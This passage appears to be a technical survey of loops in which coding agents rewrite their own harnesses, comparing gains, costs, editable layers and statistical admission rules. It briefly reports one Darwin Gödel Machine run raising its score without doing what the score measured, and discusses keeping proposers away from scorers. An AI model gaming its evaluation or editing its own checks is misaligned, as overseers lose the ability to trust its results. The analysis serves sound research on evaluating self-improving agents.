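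In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code running Opus 4.6 writes harnesses for other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations. The system compares them on measures such as accuracy and context length, and tracks the Pareto frontier, the versions that no other version beats on every measure at once. Claude Code can start from any earlier version, including those off the frontier.

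Each version of the harness has a folder with its code, scores and full traces. A single evaluation can generate up to 10 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once, so the proposer searches the folders with shell commands. In a run on Terminal-Bench 2, it read a median of 82 files per iteration, split about equally between the code of earlier harnesses and their traces.

Access to the traces seems to matter a lot. On a text-classification task, Lee and colleagues varied what the proposer could access and measured the accuracy of the harnesses it wrote.

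| What the proposer could read | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and model-written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The summaries made almost no difference, perhaps because they left out the details that explained the failures. The test didn't involve coding agents, though, and the accuracies come from the same examples that guided the search.

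The log of the Terminal-Bench run shows how a proposer can use such a history. The starting harness scored 64.4%. The first two candidates fixed plausible bugs but also changed the prompt, and their scores fell to 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer found the same new cleanup instructions in both and attributed the agent's deletion of files it still needed to them. It then tested the bug fixes with the original prompt and got 63.3%. Three more attempts also scored below the starting harness.

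For the seventh candidate, the proposer kept the existing control flow and added a shell command that runs before the first model call. The command collects the working directory, a file listing, the installed languages and package managers, and the available memory, and the harness puts the result into the opening prompt. This was the best candidate in the run. The addition is about 80 lines of code and saves the agent the two to four turns it would typically spend finding out what is installed.

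Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, object to relying on a stronger outside agent to propose harness edits because it may be expensive, may not exist for the most capable models, and may misjudge failures that differ from its own. In their system, the model that does the tasks also proposes the edits while running under the current harness. They compare each model only with itself, so the experiments don't show whether a stronger proposer would have found better edits.

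### Self-Harness in three stages

Self-Harness starts from a short prompt and basic tools for files and the shell. The model may edit one file of declared settings that define the harness. These include instructions for starting work, verifying results and recovering from errors, as well as subagents, skills and limits on tool use. The model's weights, the scorer and the budget stay fixed.

For *weakness mining*, the system runs the current harness on a held-in set of tasks, whose traces it may use as evidence. It labels each failure with what the scorer rejected, how the agent's behavior contributed, and the general pattern that behavior fits. It groups failures only if all three labels match. Two runs that both time out may therefore land in different groups, for instance if one agent repeated a failing command and the other waited for a slow download. The system passes the groups to the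 model, with the most common and most fixable patterns first.

In the harness proposal step, the model writes several distinct edits, each aimed at one pattern and limited to the settings needed to address it. The model also sees examples of behavior to preserve and summaries of earlier attempts. With each edit, it records the pattern, the setting it changed, the effect it expects and what might go wrong. It should not write edits for patterns that reflect a hard task or a limit of the model.

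In one task, an agent running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote a required script, failed several times to modify it, deleted it and stopped. One edit to the harness added code that responds to a tool error with an instruction to find the missing file and create it immediately. With this and the other retained edits, the agent recreated the script, fixed it and checked the output.

*Proposal validation.* The system runs each candidate on the held-in tasks and on a held-out set, whose traces the proposer never sees. Let Δ<sub>in</sub> and Δ<sub>ho</sub> be the changes in the number of passes on the two sets. The system accepts an edit only if

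Δ<sub>in</sub> ≥ 0,  Δ<sub>ho</sub> ≥ 0,  and  max(Δ<sub>in</sub>, Δ<sub>ho</sub>) > 0

An edit that gains ten passes on one set and loses one on the other therefore fails. If several edits pass in the same round, the system merges them into the next harness. The rule applies to each edit separately, so two edits that help alone could still interfere once merged. The next round would then measure its candidates against the weaker combination.

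Hangfan Zhang and colleagues ran each harness twice on each of 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their percentages imply 43 held-in tasks and 21 held-out tasks, or 86 and 42 attempts per harness.

| Model | Held-in pass rate | Held-out pass rate | Additional held-out passes, of 42 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% to 50.0% | 40.5% to 61.9% | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% to 36.0% | 23.8% to 38.1% | 6 |
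| GLM-5 | 47.7% to 57.0% | 42.9% to 57.1% | 6 |

The held-out tasks aren't a fully independent test, because the system used them to decide which edits to keep. The proposer didn't see these tasks, but the system ran every candidate on them. Edits that did well on these 21 tasks by luck were more likely to be kept, which inflates the final score. The size of this effect depends on how many candidates the system tried and how noisy the runs were. The rule also rejects any edit that lowers the score on either set, so it is less surprising that no final harness did worse on either.

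MiniMax M2.5's result fits this concern. It gained 21 points on the held-out tasks but only 7 on the tasks whose failures had motivated the edits. The edits may well generalize, but one would normally expect the larger gain on the tasks the proposer had studied. Testing on a fresh set of tasks, not used until the end, would distinguish between the two explanations.

The improvement on both sets also appeared on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 180 from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, but its size varied widely. GLM-5's overall pass rate on AppWorld rose from 44.4% to 85.0%. Its final harness had two new rules, which required the agent to read every page of a list before changing any records and to finish tasks that only call for an action differently from requests for information. On the held-out part of SWE-bench Verified, the same model's pass rate rose from 48.5% to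 50.0%, or one more pass in 66 attempts.

### How much the starting harness matters

| System | What the loop may edit | Test tasks | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Its whole Python codebase | 50 from SWE-bench Verified | 17% to 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own codebase, without the archive and parent selection | Up to 200 from SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% to 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The same | 50 from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages | 14.0% to 38.0% |
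| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its own code | 60 from SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% after |
| Meta-Harness, with Opus 4.6 | A Python program that wraps the model | 89 from Terminal-Bench 2 | 74.7% to 76.4% |
| Meta-Harness, with Haiku 4.5 | The same | The same 89 | 33.7% to 37.6% |
| Self-Harness, three models | Declared settings in one file | 64 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 42.2% to 53.9%, 18.0% to 36.7%, 46.1% to 57.0% |

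The harnesses that improved most started out weak. At first, SICA could change a file only by overwriting all of it, and so could the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both soon wrote tools for editing part of a file, which Pi offers by default. SICA's time limit also lowered its initial score, and Robeyns and colleagues say that much of the early improvement came from faster editing. When Jenny Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into their starting harness, it solved 19.0% of 200 tasks, compared with 59.5% in the best harness that the search had found with an older model. Much of the improvement in both systems came from removing obstacles that a good hand-built harness wouldn't have had.

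Meta-Harness had a harder starting point, because its "before" scores belong to Terminus-KIRA, a strong hand-built harness and one of the two the search began with. With Opus 4.6, it gained 1.7 points, or about one and a half of the 89 tasks, and the search used the same tasks as the final test. Lee and colleagues defend this as standard practice for a small and expensive benchmark, and they checked the harnesses for text copied from particular tasks. Still, a gain this small could be mostly selection and noise. Another harness on the leaderboard, ForgeCode, scored 81.8% with the same model, although Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result from its public code.

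Reusing test tasks can exaggerate larger gains too. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided its search. On the full benchmark, the same agent still improved, but by 16.5 points, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gain on the search tasks was about 45% larger than the gain on the full benchmark.

All these results also depend on the scorer measuring the right thing. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Designers usually prevent the proposer from changing the scorer and some of the system around it. Meta-Harness, for example, runs its evaluations outside the proposer and specifies which files the proposer may edit. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) applies Meta-Harness and another loop, Agentic Harness Engineering, to mini-SWE-agent. It lets both loops change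 the prompt, execution logic and tools, but not the interface or the execution environment. SICA is less strict. Two of its four benchmarks are part of the agent's codebase, and the agent assembled them when the researchers prompted it to.

### Time and money per accepted change

The papers rarely report the cost of an accepted change, but some give totals that allow a rough estimate. SICA's 15 iterations cost about $7,000, and four of the resulting versions set a new high on SWE-bench Verified, or about $1,750 each. SICA selects versions by its combined utility, so it may have accepted a different number. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and cost about $22,000 for 80 candidates. The system discarded candidates that no longer worked, so each accepted change cost at least about $275 on average.

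| System | Task runs to score one candidate | Time | Money | Per accepted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | More than 100 | About 1 hour to write an edit, plus scoring | $7,000 for 15 candidates | About $1,750 per new high |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 10, 60 or 200 | 2 weeks for 80 candidates | $22,000 | At least 4.2 hours and $275 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Not given | 512 hours for the search | Not given | Not given |
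| Meta-Harness | 89 or more on Terminal-Bench 2 | A few hours for a typical run | Not given | Not given |
| Self-Harness | 128 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 200 on SWE-bench Verified, 360 on AppWorld | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Based on these figures, a loop can find useful changes within hours or weeks without a person choosing them. That can be fast compared with manual development. On the 50 Polyglot tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent far outscored Aider, a coding agent whose developer had been testing it against that benchmark for over a year. The loop is still very slow compared with an agent writing and loading a tool during a session.

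The delay comes mostly from testing, which takes about as long for a one-line edit as for a rewrite of the control loop. Narrowing what the agent may edit therefore does little to speed up these systems, and testing in stages helps more. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent 10 tasks, adds 50 if the agent can still edit code, and adds another 140 only if it has solved more than 40% and ranks among the top two. Lee and colleagues recommend checking that the new harness loads and runs, which eliminates most broken candidates in seconds.

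The table doesn't show which system is most efficient. The two-week figure is elapsed time, with two iterations running in parallel, while the 512-hour figure may add together work that ran simultaneously. Researchers also choose how long to run a search. *HERO* (2026), which reran Meta-Harness with GPT-5 as the proposer on database and programming tasks, set a budget that allowed between 4 and 11 iterations of three candidates each.

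Costs depend on the model and on how much work the harness makes it do. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) estimates that a full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine with newer Claude models costs about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. It also estimates a cost of $370 per 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about $6 each. Xia and colleagues paid $0.68 per issue with the same model in Live-SWE-agent.

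Accepted changes differ in how much they improve the agent. In the best agent from *Group-Evolving Agents*, one patch to the testing logic raised the score by 22 points, while three revisions of the editing tools added 1, 5 and 2 points. A loop that accepts many small improvements can therefore cost less per change than another loop and still improve the agent less.

The cost per later task is more useful for deciding whether to run a loop. SICA's average cost per problem fell from $1.91 to $1.70, so it would take about 33,000 problems to recover the search's $7,000 cost from that saving. The loop is easier to justify by the extra tasks the agent solves. If SICA's gain of 36 percentage points carried over to new tasks, the search would cost about $20 per additional solved task over 1,000 tasks, and about $200 over 100. A vendor or a large team could spread the expense over enough work to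 justify it, but a single developer working on one project would usually do better to start with a good existing harness.

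## Which layers of the harness are worth opening to the agent

The systems that rewrite their harness between tasks differ in how much of it they may edit. Their scores don't show whether editing more of it helps, because they also use different models, tasks and starting harnesses. A useful comparison would keep those the same and change only which layer the agent may edit: instructions, memory, tools, middleware or the control loop. Middleware is code that runs between the steps of the loop and can change what passes between them. Hooks are a simple form of middleware.

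### Seven kinds of component in separate files

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent may edit seven kinds of component, each in its own files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware, skills, subagent settings and long-term memory. The agent can add middleware without touching the prompt, and it commits each change to Git separately so the system can undo it. The starting harness has only a shell tool, because a harness already tuned to the benchmark would have made it hard to tell where a gain came from. The agent can't change the run records, the scorer or the model's settings, and it can't delete the original prompt.

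The agent records every edit in a change manifest, noting the failure, the files changed and why it chose that kind of component. It also lists the tasks it expects the edit to fix and those the edit might break. In the next round, the system compares these predictions with the results and undoes edits that didn't work. If a failure survives two or more rounds of fixes at one layer, the agent's instructions are to try another. In the SymPy case, if a line about `bin/test` didn't stop the failed `pytest` calls, the agent should consider a wrapper tool or a hook before writing a more forceful line.

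The agent predicted which tasks it would fix much better than which it would break. Averaged over nine rounds, 33.7% of the tasks it expected to fix did start passing, and its lists covered 51.4% of the tasks that started passing. Both figures are about five times what random guessing would give. For tasks that stopped passing, the figures were 11.8% and 11.1%, only about twice the random level. A reviewer who relied on the agent's list of at-risk tasks would have missed almost nine in ten tasks that broke.

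Ten rounds with GPT-5.4 took about 32 hours and raised the score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex CLI scored 71.9%. As with Meta-Harness, the search and the final score used the same tasks, so selection may account for part of the gain. Lin and colleagues then added each of four components from the final harness, alone, to the starting harness.

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks | What the component contains |
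|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 69.7% | 51.7% | |
| With the new memory | 75.3% | 63.3% | 12 lessons about edge cases |
| With the new tools | 73.0% | 46.7% | A shell tool of 1,364 lines |
| With the new middleware | 71.9% | 50.0% | A check before the agent finishes |
| With the new system prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% | 79 lines of general working rules |
| All four | 77.0% | 53.3% | |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from tools, middleware and memory, and that the prompt alone makes the agent worse. They contrast "factual harness structure" with strategy written as prose. But memory, which produced the largest gain of any single component, is also text that the model reads, so the table gives little reason to prefer code to text. In the table, specific lessons seem to help more than general rules, although the lessons came from the same 89 tasks and may partly describe them.

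The differences are also small. The agent solved about five more tasks with the memory than with the starting harness, three more with the tools and two more with the middleware, but two fewer with the prompt. Rerunning an unchanged harness could easily shift the score by two tasks, so the prompt may not have caused the drop.

The ablation measures how much a finished component helps by itself, not what the loop would have achieved if the agent could edit only that layer. The prompt developed alongside the tools, middleware and memory, and its rules depended on them, so an agent limited to the prompt would probably have written a different one. Two other methods started from the same harness and didn't change its code. ACE, which writes a playbook for the model, reached 68.9%, and TF-GRPO, which reinforces successful sequences of tool calls, reached 72.3%. They also search differently, so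 the choice of layers doesn't fully explain the gap to 77.0%.

### Skill edits and runtime edits

*SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026) applies nearly the same procedure to text and to code. A coding agent reads the traces of a batch of runs, looks for shared failures and makes a small edit, which the system keeps if the score on separate validation tasks improves. SkillOpt-Lite edits a skill, and its extension HarnessOpt edits the scripts that run the agent. The table gives the accuracy of both methods on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks.

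| Model | Initial skill | Skill edits | Runtime edits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 29.9% | 66.2% | 76.5% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 79.4% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 79.7% | 83.6% | 85.8% |

Runtime edits did better than skill edits with every model, by 10.3 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 3.9 for GPT-5.5. But skill edits alone achieved 76% to 88% of the improvement from making both. Adding the improved skill to the runtime edits solved only three to six more tasks out of 281, a total inferred from the percentages. The two kinds of edits mostly fixed the same failures, so whichever layer the agent edits first will seem to account for most of the improvement.

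For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, the runtime edits showed more of each spreadsheet in the preview and added a step in which the agent checks its answer. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-nano often got stuck repeating themselves after a tool failed, so HarnessOpt added code that detects the repetition and retries with less reasoning. Code suits this problem because a model stuck in a loop may not follow an instruction to leave it.

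These results may overstate the value of opening the runtime. Shen and colleagues chose SpreadsheetBench because runtime edits changed little, or weren't needed, on most of their six datasets. Skill edits could still help a lot on the others, raising GPT-5.5's score on the mathematics set LiveMath from 36.6% to 73.6%. The runtime condition also wasn't limited to code changes, since HarnessOpt begins with a user-approved redesign that can change the prompt's context. Wei and colleagues add that the comparison didn't match costs.

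The paper also highlights that GPT-5.4-nano with HarnessOpt beat GPT-5.5 with the older SkillOpt method, which scored 76.2%. But GPT-5.5 scored 79.7% with the newer skill edits, so this result depends on giving the stronger model the weaker optimizer.

*EMHO* (2026) compares skill edits with full-harness edits for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space, and reports substantially larger average gains for the full harness. Both kinds of edit captured similar lessons about blocked paths and repeated actions. A skill could only give the model instructions for responding, while harness code could also detect the repetition and make sure the next planning step accounted for it.

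### What optimizers edit when they can edit anything

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*, gave coding agents the full program of another agent and a budget of eight evaluations to improve it. The program's model, GPT-4.1 mini, stayed fixed. Across 105 runs on five benchmarks, the best configurations gained an average of about 8% to 9% on the three benchmarks that require tools. They gained almost nothing on the two that mainly test reasoning. (The conference version by Ursekar and colleagues counts 120 runs.)

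The coding agents almost always turned to the prompt first and strongly favored prompt edits over structural ones. One configuration could edit only prompts, tool descriptions and parameters. Comparing it with the unrestricted configurations shows little about the value of the other layers, because the unrestricted agents rarely edited them. Agentic Harness Engineering discourages this habit by requiring a reason for each choice of component.

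The instructions given to the coding agents also affected how much the results varied. A template with a library of design patterns and a four-phase procedure led to higher peak results but also more variance and occasional severe regressions. Another template discouraged complex new tools and instructed agents to make one change at a time, which gave smaller but steadier gains. A developer can therefore make the results more predictable by changing the instructions, without closing any layer to the agent.

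Improvements found with one model often failed to carry over to others, but the harness from Agentic Harness Engineering raised scores by 5.1 to 10.1 points with models from three other families. This may be because prompt edits suit how a particular model behaves, while tools and recorded facts are useful to most models. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

### MOSS and the case for source code

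Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, make the strongest claim for opening the code. Their system modifies OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through Slack, Discord and other channels. They give four reasons why an agent should be able to edit source code as well as text:

- Programming languages are Turing-complete, so code can express agent designs that prompts, skills and memory can't.
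- A code edit can do anything that a text edit can do, but the reverse isn't true.
- Code takes effect deterministically, whether or not the model reads and follows an instruction.
- Code doesn't lose its effect as a context grows longer and fixes accumulate.

Editing prompts can't fix some faults, such as a harness that sends messages to the wrong place or runs its hooks in the wrong order. Code is Turing-complete and allows a wider range of edits, but that doesn't mean the agent will find the useful ones. The coding agents in VeRO could edit the whole program, yet they mostly edited prompts. With more possible edits, the search can also go wrong in more ways, and the reviewer has more to check.

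MOSS has a cautious procedure for putting a change into use:

1. A scheduled scan collects parts of recent conversations in which the agent did badly, and users can report others. By default, a batch closes after eight such parts.
2. An external coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, diagnoses the batch, plans a fix and writes it. Separate review steps must approve the plan and the code.
3. MOSS builds the new version and replays the batch several times in isolated containers. It scores the results against criteria that it fixed before the first edit.
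4. If the new version succeeds, MOSS notifies the user and waits for approval.
5. MOSS then replaces the running container but keeps the user's sessions, memory and credentials. For up to 90 seconds it checks the new container every five seconds. Three passes in a row complete the swap, and otherwise MOSS restores the last good version.

The final checks confirm that the system is running, but they don't test the quality of its answers. A version that starts normally and then handles other users' requests badly would pass.

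The evidence for MOSS comes from two office tasks, each in Chinese and English. After one edit, the mean score over these four versions rose from 0.25 to 0.61, with three trials of each. The failures and the final scores came from the same tasks. One task rose from 0.21 to 0.90 in English but only from 0.22 to 0.46 in Chinese. Its English version was the only one of the four whose average passed the benchmark's threshold of 0.75. For this test, the system approved the swap automatically.

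Cai and colleagues didn't try a text fix for the same failures, so the result doesn't show that the agent needed to edit code. The edit added 177 lines across three files. It blocked shell commands that combine several lookups and inserted a hint about tool use when a result covered several items. The block is deterministic. The hint appears reliably, but the model must still read and follow it, as it would a line in a skill.

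### Whether text fixes weaken as they pile up

The argument about accumulation is plausible because the model rereads its instructions on every turn, and each new fix competes with the old ones for its attention. But Cai and colleagues don't measure this effect.

The most relevant large study is *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 679 rule files containing 25,532 rules from GitHub and ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times on SWE-bench Verified. Its main tests used 58 issues that the agent had solved once or twice in three attempts without rules. The pass rate stayed between 59% and 67% as the number of rules varied from 0 to 50. It was 60.3% with no rules and 66.7% with 50.

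This is evidence that up to 50 general rules don't greatly reduce performance. The model may still follow each rule less closely, because the study measured only solved issues, and an agent could solve an issue while ignoring most of its rules. Each run also used a fixed file for a single task, whereas Cai and colleagues are concerned about fixes that accumulate over weeks.

The content of the rules seemed to matter little. Random rules and carefully chosen ones both gave a pass rate of 63.8%, and rules for the wrong kind of programming did slightly better than relevant ones. All seven sets of rules beat the 50.0% that the agent scored without rules. Xing Zhang and colleagues suggest that any set of rules may prompt the model to work more carefully. However, in their experiment on the number of rules, the agent scored 60.3% without rules on the same 58 issues. The best two sets solved only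 two more issues than that, and three sets solved fewer. Much of the apparent benefit could therefore come from the 50.0% baseline being low by chance.

The experiments also excluded project-specific rules, which made up 64.9% of the collection. The SymPy line about `bin/test` is such a rule, and its content clearly mattered. The finding that content hardly matters therefore applies only to general advice. The unhelpful prompt in Agentic Harness Engineering also contained general advice.

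In a smaller experiment on 35 issues, the researchers removed 18 rules one at a time. The pass rate fell by more than five points when they removed any of three rules, all prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code". It rose by more than five points when they removed any of four others, all of which told the agent to do something, such as follow the code style. Removing any of the remaining 11 made little difference. The pattern disappears with a ten-point cutoff, and a test without a cutoff shows no significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.13). Prohibitions may be safer for an agent to add to its own instructions, but this hypothesis needs testing with other agents.

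Some evidence favors having less text. *SkillMOO* (2026) examined edits to bundles of skills for software engineering. Removing peripheral or misaligned skills raised the pass rate in 8 of 11 edits, while adding skills that seemed to be missing raised it in none of 5 edits. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent used 29% more tokens per issue with ACE's text playbook than with the starting harness, and its score did not improve. With the full harness from Agentic Harness Engineering, it used 12% fewer tokens.

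Code fixes don't need rereading, but they can become outdated too. The middleware and limits in that harness suited GPT-5.4's high reasoning setting, where the gain was 7.3 points, compared with 2.3 points at the settings just below and above it. Lin and colleagues attribute the smaller gains partly to the step budget and time limit. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of 118 agent failures, includes false alarms from automatic guardrails, including one that recurred weeks later. It also describes fixes that caused new failures, such as a background timer added to keep agents from editing out-of-date copies of files.

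An outdated hook applies the wrong rule every time it runs. A model may notice that an outdated instruction conflicts with the project, though Codex CLI's rewrites show that it may not. For both hooks and instructions, whether each fix still applies may matter more than how many fixes there are.

### Damage outside the edited component

A code change can harm parts of the harness that the agent never edited. Wei and colleagues point out that it can change a component's output or the state that several components share. Suppose an edit makes the `run_tests` wrapper shorten error traces, which separate memory code uses to save lessons from failed tests. The memory code then has less information to work with, even though it hasn't changed. Testing the wrapper alone would not reveal the problem.

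The components in Agentic Harness Engineering interfered with one another in a similar way. The separate gains from memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. On the hard tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the full harness 53.3%, a difference of three tasks. Lin and colleagues explain that the memory, middleware and prompt all pushed the agent to verify its work before finishing, so it spent turns repeating the same checks. Two of these three are text, so the risk isn't unique to code. But code can interfere without the model seeing any change, which makes the cause harder to find in the transcript.

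### Gains by layer

| Layer | Most direct evidence | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Two fewer tasks out of 89 with the new prompt alone; unclear benefit from general rules | No loop limited to the prompt but otherwise the same |
| Memory | Five more tasks out of 89 | The lessons came from the test tasks |
| Skills | 76% to 88% of the combined gain on SpreadsheetBench | No equivalent test on repository work |
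| Tools | Three more tasks out of 89; gains of 3.2 to 4.8 points for Live-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent also added reminders to reflect |
| Middleware and hooks | Two more tasks out of 89 | The gain is small enough to be noise |
| Control loop | No separate measurement | HarnessOpt changed it together with other parts |

Memory and project-specific text gave the largest gains relative to how much of the harness they opened to the agent. Twelve lessons helped the agent solve more additional tasks than 1,364 lines of tool code did, and a reviewer can read the lessons in minutes. Tools are the next layer most worth opening. Their gain per line was smaller, but Live-SWE-agent's results suggest that they can help even without a prior search on the same tasks.

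Hooks and other middleware are worth opening to the agent for faults that written instructions handle badly, such as a model repeating a failed action. The case for letting an agent rewrite the control loop is weaker. Agentic Harness Engineering did not let the agent edit the framework's own loop and still beat Codex CLI, and the best candidate in Meta-Harness's Terminal-Bench run kept the existing control flow. These results show that substantial improvements were possible without changing the loop, but not that changing it is useless.

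No study of coding agents has varied only the editable layers while giving each search the same proposer, evidence and budget. HarnessOpt and EMHO come closest, but one studied spreadsheets and the other embodied agents. *MoMHa* (2026) compares methods that edit only instructions with one that rewrites the whole program, across fourteen domains. Those methods also use different search algorithms, so a difference in score could come from the algorithm or from how much the method can edit.

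## How much evidence it takes to accept a change

Self-Harness can accept an edit that yields just one extra pass, and Meta-Harness's gain with Opus 4.6 was about one and a half tasks. Luck can easily produce margins this small. A developer can use probability theory to work out how large a margin has to be and whether that size depends on how much of the harness the agent may edit.

### An admission rule

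Wei and colleagues derive a rule from standard results. A system runs *T* rounds and considers up to *K* candidate changes in each. After fixing the candidates, it draws *m* new tasks that played no part in earlier steps, and runs the current harness and every candidate on them. It accepts a candidate only if the measured gain is larger than

√(2 ln(*KT*/δ) / *m*)

Here δ is the risk, over the whole run, of accepting even one change that doesn't really help. With pass-or-fail scoring, the derivation goes as follows:

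1. Give each task +1 if only the candidate passes it, −1 if only the current harness does, and 0 otherwise. The average over the *m* tasks is the measured gain. The true gain is the average over all the tasks that the system might have drawn.
2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can push an average of independent values between −1 and 1. The chance that the measured gain exceeds the true gain by *t* or more is at most exp(−*mt*²/2).
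3. The run makes up to *KT* comparisons. If each one has at most a δ/*KT* chance of misleading the system, the chance that any of them does is at most δ.
4. Setting exp(−*mt*²/2) equal to δ/*KT* and solving for *t* gives the threshold.

A candidate that clears the threshold has a true gain above zero, though it may be much smaller than the measured gain. The tasks come from an equal mix of the kinds of work in all rounds so far, so the guarantee applies to the average gain over that mix.

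### The number of tasks

The numbers below are calculated from the formula with δ = 0.05 and don't come from Wei and colleagues. For a single comparison, accepting a measured gain of 10 points takes 2 ln(20)/0.1², or about 600 tasks. With 10 candidates a round for 20 rounds, the system makes 200 comparisons and needs about 1,660 tasks per round. Each round needs new tasks, so the whole run uses about 33,000.

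| New tasks per round | Gain needed, one comparison | Gain needed, 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 21 (Self-Harness's held-out set) | 53 points | 89 points |
| 89 (Terminal-Bench 2) | 26 points | 43 points |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 11 points | 18 points |
| 600 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 1,660 | 6 points | 10 points |

Going from one comparison to 200 less than triples the number of tasks needed per round, because *KT* appears inside a logarithm. The size of the gain matters far more, since halving it quadruples the number of tasks. A single comparison needs about 2,400 tasks for a gain of 5 points and 60,000 for a gain of 1 point. Agentic Harness Engineering gained 7.3 points over ten rounds on 89 tasks. That result would not pass as a single comparison, even if the tasks had been new.

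Testing on 33,000 tasks would also be expensive. Running 10 candidates and the current harness on every task takes about 365,000 runs. This would cost roughly $250,000 at $0.68 per run, the average cost per issue for Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Even with 600 tasks, the rule won't reliably accept a useful change. If the true gain is exactly 10 points, the measured gain will fall below 10 about half the time, and the rule will reject the change. Rerunning the same tasks doesn't help much because, as Wei and colleagues point out, repeated runs reduce the noise on each task but don't add tasks. Self-Harness's 128 runs on 64 tasks therefore count as a sample of 64.

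### Tests that need fewer tasks

The bound is conservative because it allows for every task's result to change, whereas most harness changes probably leave most results the same. Suppose a change fixes 15% of tasks and breaks 5%, for a gain of 10 points. With 80 tasks, that is 12 fixed and 4 broken. An exact test can ignore the unchanged tasks and calculate how often a useless change would do at least this well on the other 16, which is at most 3.8% of the time. So 80 tasks are enough for one comparison, instead of 600. For 200 comparisons, about 260 tasks a round are enough, or 5,200 over 20 rounds.

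This saving depends on how many task results the change alters. A change that fixes 35% of tasks and breaks 25% also gains 10 points, but it needs about 200 tasks to pass the same test. A rewrite of the control loop is more likely to fix and break many tasks than a line about one test command, because it affects every run.

A developer also has to choose the number of tasks in advance, without knowing how large the gain will be. *PACE* (2026) avoids this with a paired test that stays valid however often the system checks the results, so it can stop early when a change is clearly good and keep testing when the evidence is mixed. A test with a fixed number of tasks did as well when the gain was obvious, but it missed marginal gains with too few tasks and wasted runs with too many.

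*PACE* controls the error rate for each decision, not for the whole run, so at a rate of 5%, a run of 200 useless candidates could still accept about ten of them.

### Reusing the test tasks

The admission rule doesn't depend on how much of the harness the agent may change. An edit to CLAUDE.md and a new control loop need the same number of tasks, because the system fixes its candidates before it draws the tasks, so luck on those tasks can't affect which candidates it chooses.

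That protection disappears when the system uses the same tasks again. The results from one round then shape the candidates in the next, and the agent may end up with edits that suit those particular tasks. One remedy is a guarantee that covers every edit the agent could have made. There are at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> edits of *b* bits, so this adds *b* ln 2 to the logarithm:

*m* = 2(*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / gain²

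If the agent may only adjust settings with about a million combinations, *b* is 20, and confirming a gain of 10 points takes about 3,400 tasks. If it may write any 100 characters of text, at eight bits each, *b* is 800, and confirming the same gain takes about 111,500 tasks. Either set of tasks could be reused without limit. The bound is extremely conservative, since most strings of 100 characters are nonsense that no agent would propose, but it shows why reusing tasks is riskier when the agent may change more.

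Hiding the tasks from the proposer, as Self-Harness does, doesn't solve the problem, because each acceptance or rejection still reveals something about them. Wei and colleagues note that Self-Harness's held-out split lacks the independence that the rule assumes. The screening in HarnessBank, another system that evolves harnesses, also lacks it, because HarnessBank reuses its training tasks before a separate final test. Even if the proposer learned only a yes or no for each of 200 candidates, there would be 2<sup>200</sup> possible sequences of answers. Covering all of them takes about 28,300 tasks, not many fewer than the 33,000 new ones. Wei and colleagues recommend either new tasks or statistical methods designed for reuse. They add that a merged edit needs a new test if the system used the validation results to choose the edit's parts.

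### Small losses add up

A change can raise the average score while lowering the score on one kind of task. By the same formula, it takes about 2,400 tasks of one kind to show that a change with no measured loss lowers the score on that kind by less than 5 points. Protecting 20 behaviors at once takes about 4,800 tasks for each, or 96,000 in total. The mutable surface determines how many behaviors a change can damage. A wrapper for `bin/test` affects little besides test runs, while a new way of building the context could affect everything.

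Losses too small to detect can also accumulate. Let *R*<sub>s</sub>(*H*) be the average loss of harness *H* on the tasks of round *s*, and let ε<sub>s,u</sub> be the most that the change in a later round *u* may add to it. Then, by round *k*,

*R*<sub>s</sub>(*H*<sub>k</sub>) − *R*<sub>s</sub>(*H*<sub>s</sub>) ≤ ε<sub>s,s+1</sub> + … + ε<sub>s,k</sub>

If every change may cost up to 1 point, 20 changes may cost up to 20. Wei and colleagues combine this with a limit on how far the original measurement could have been off:

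expected loss now ≤ expected measured loss in round *s* + β<sub>s,s</sub> + the sum of the permitted losses

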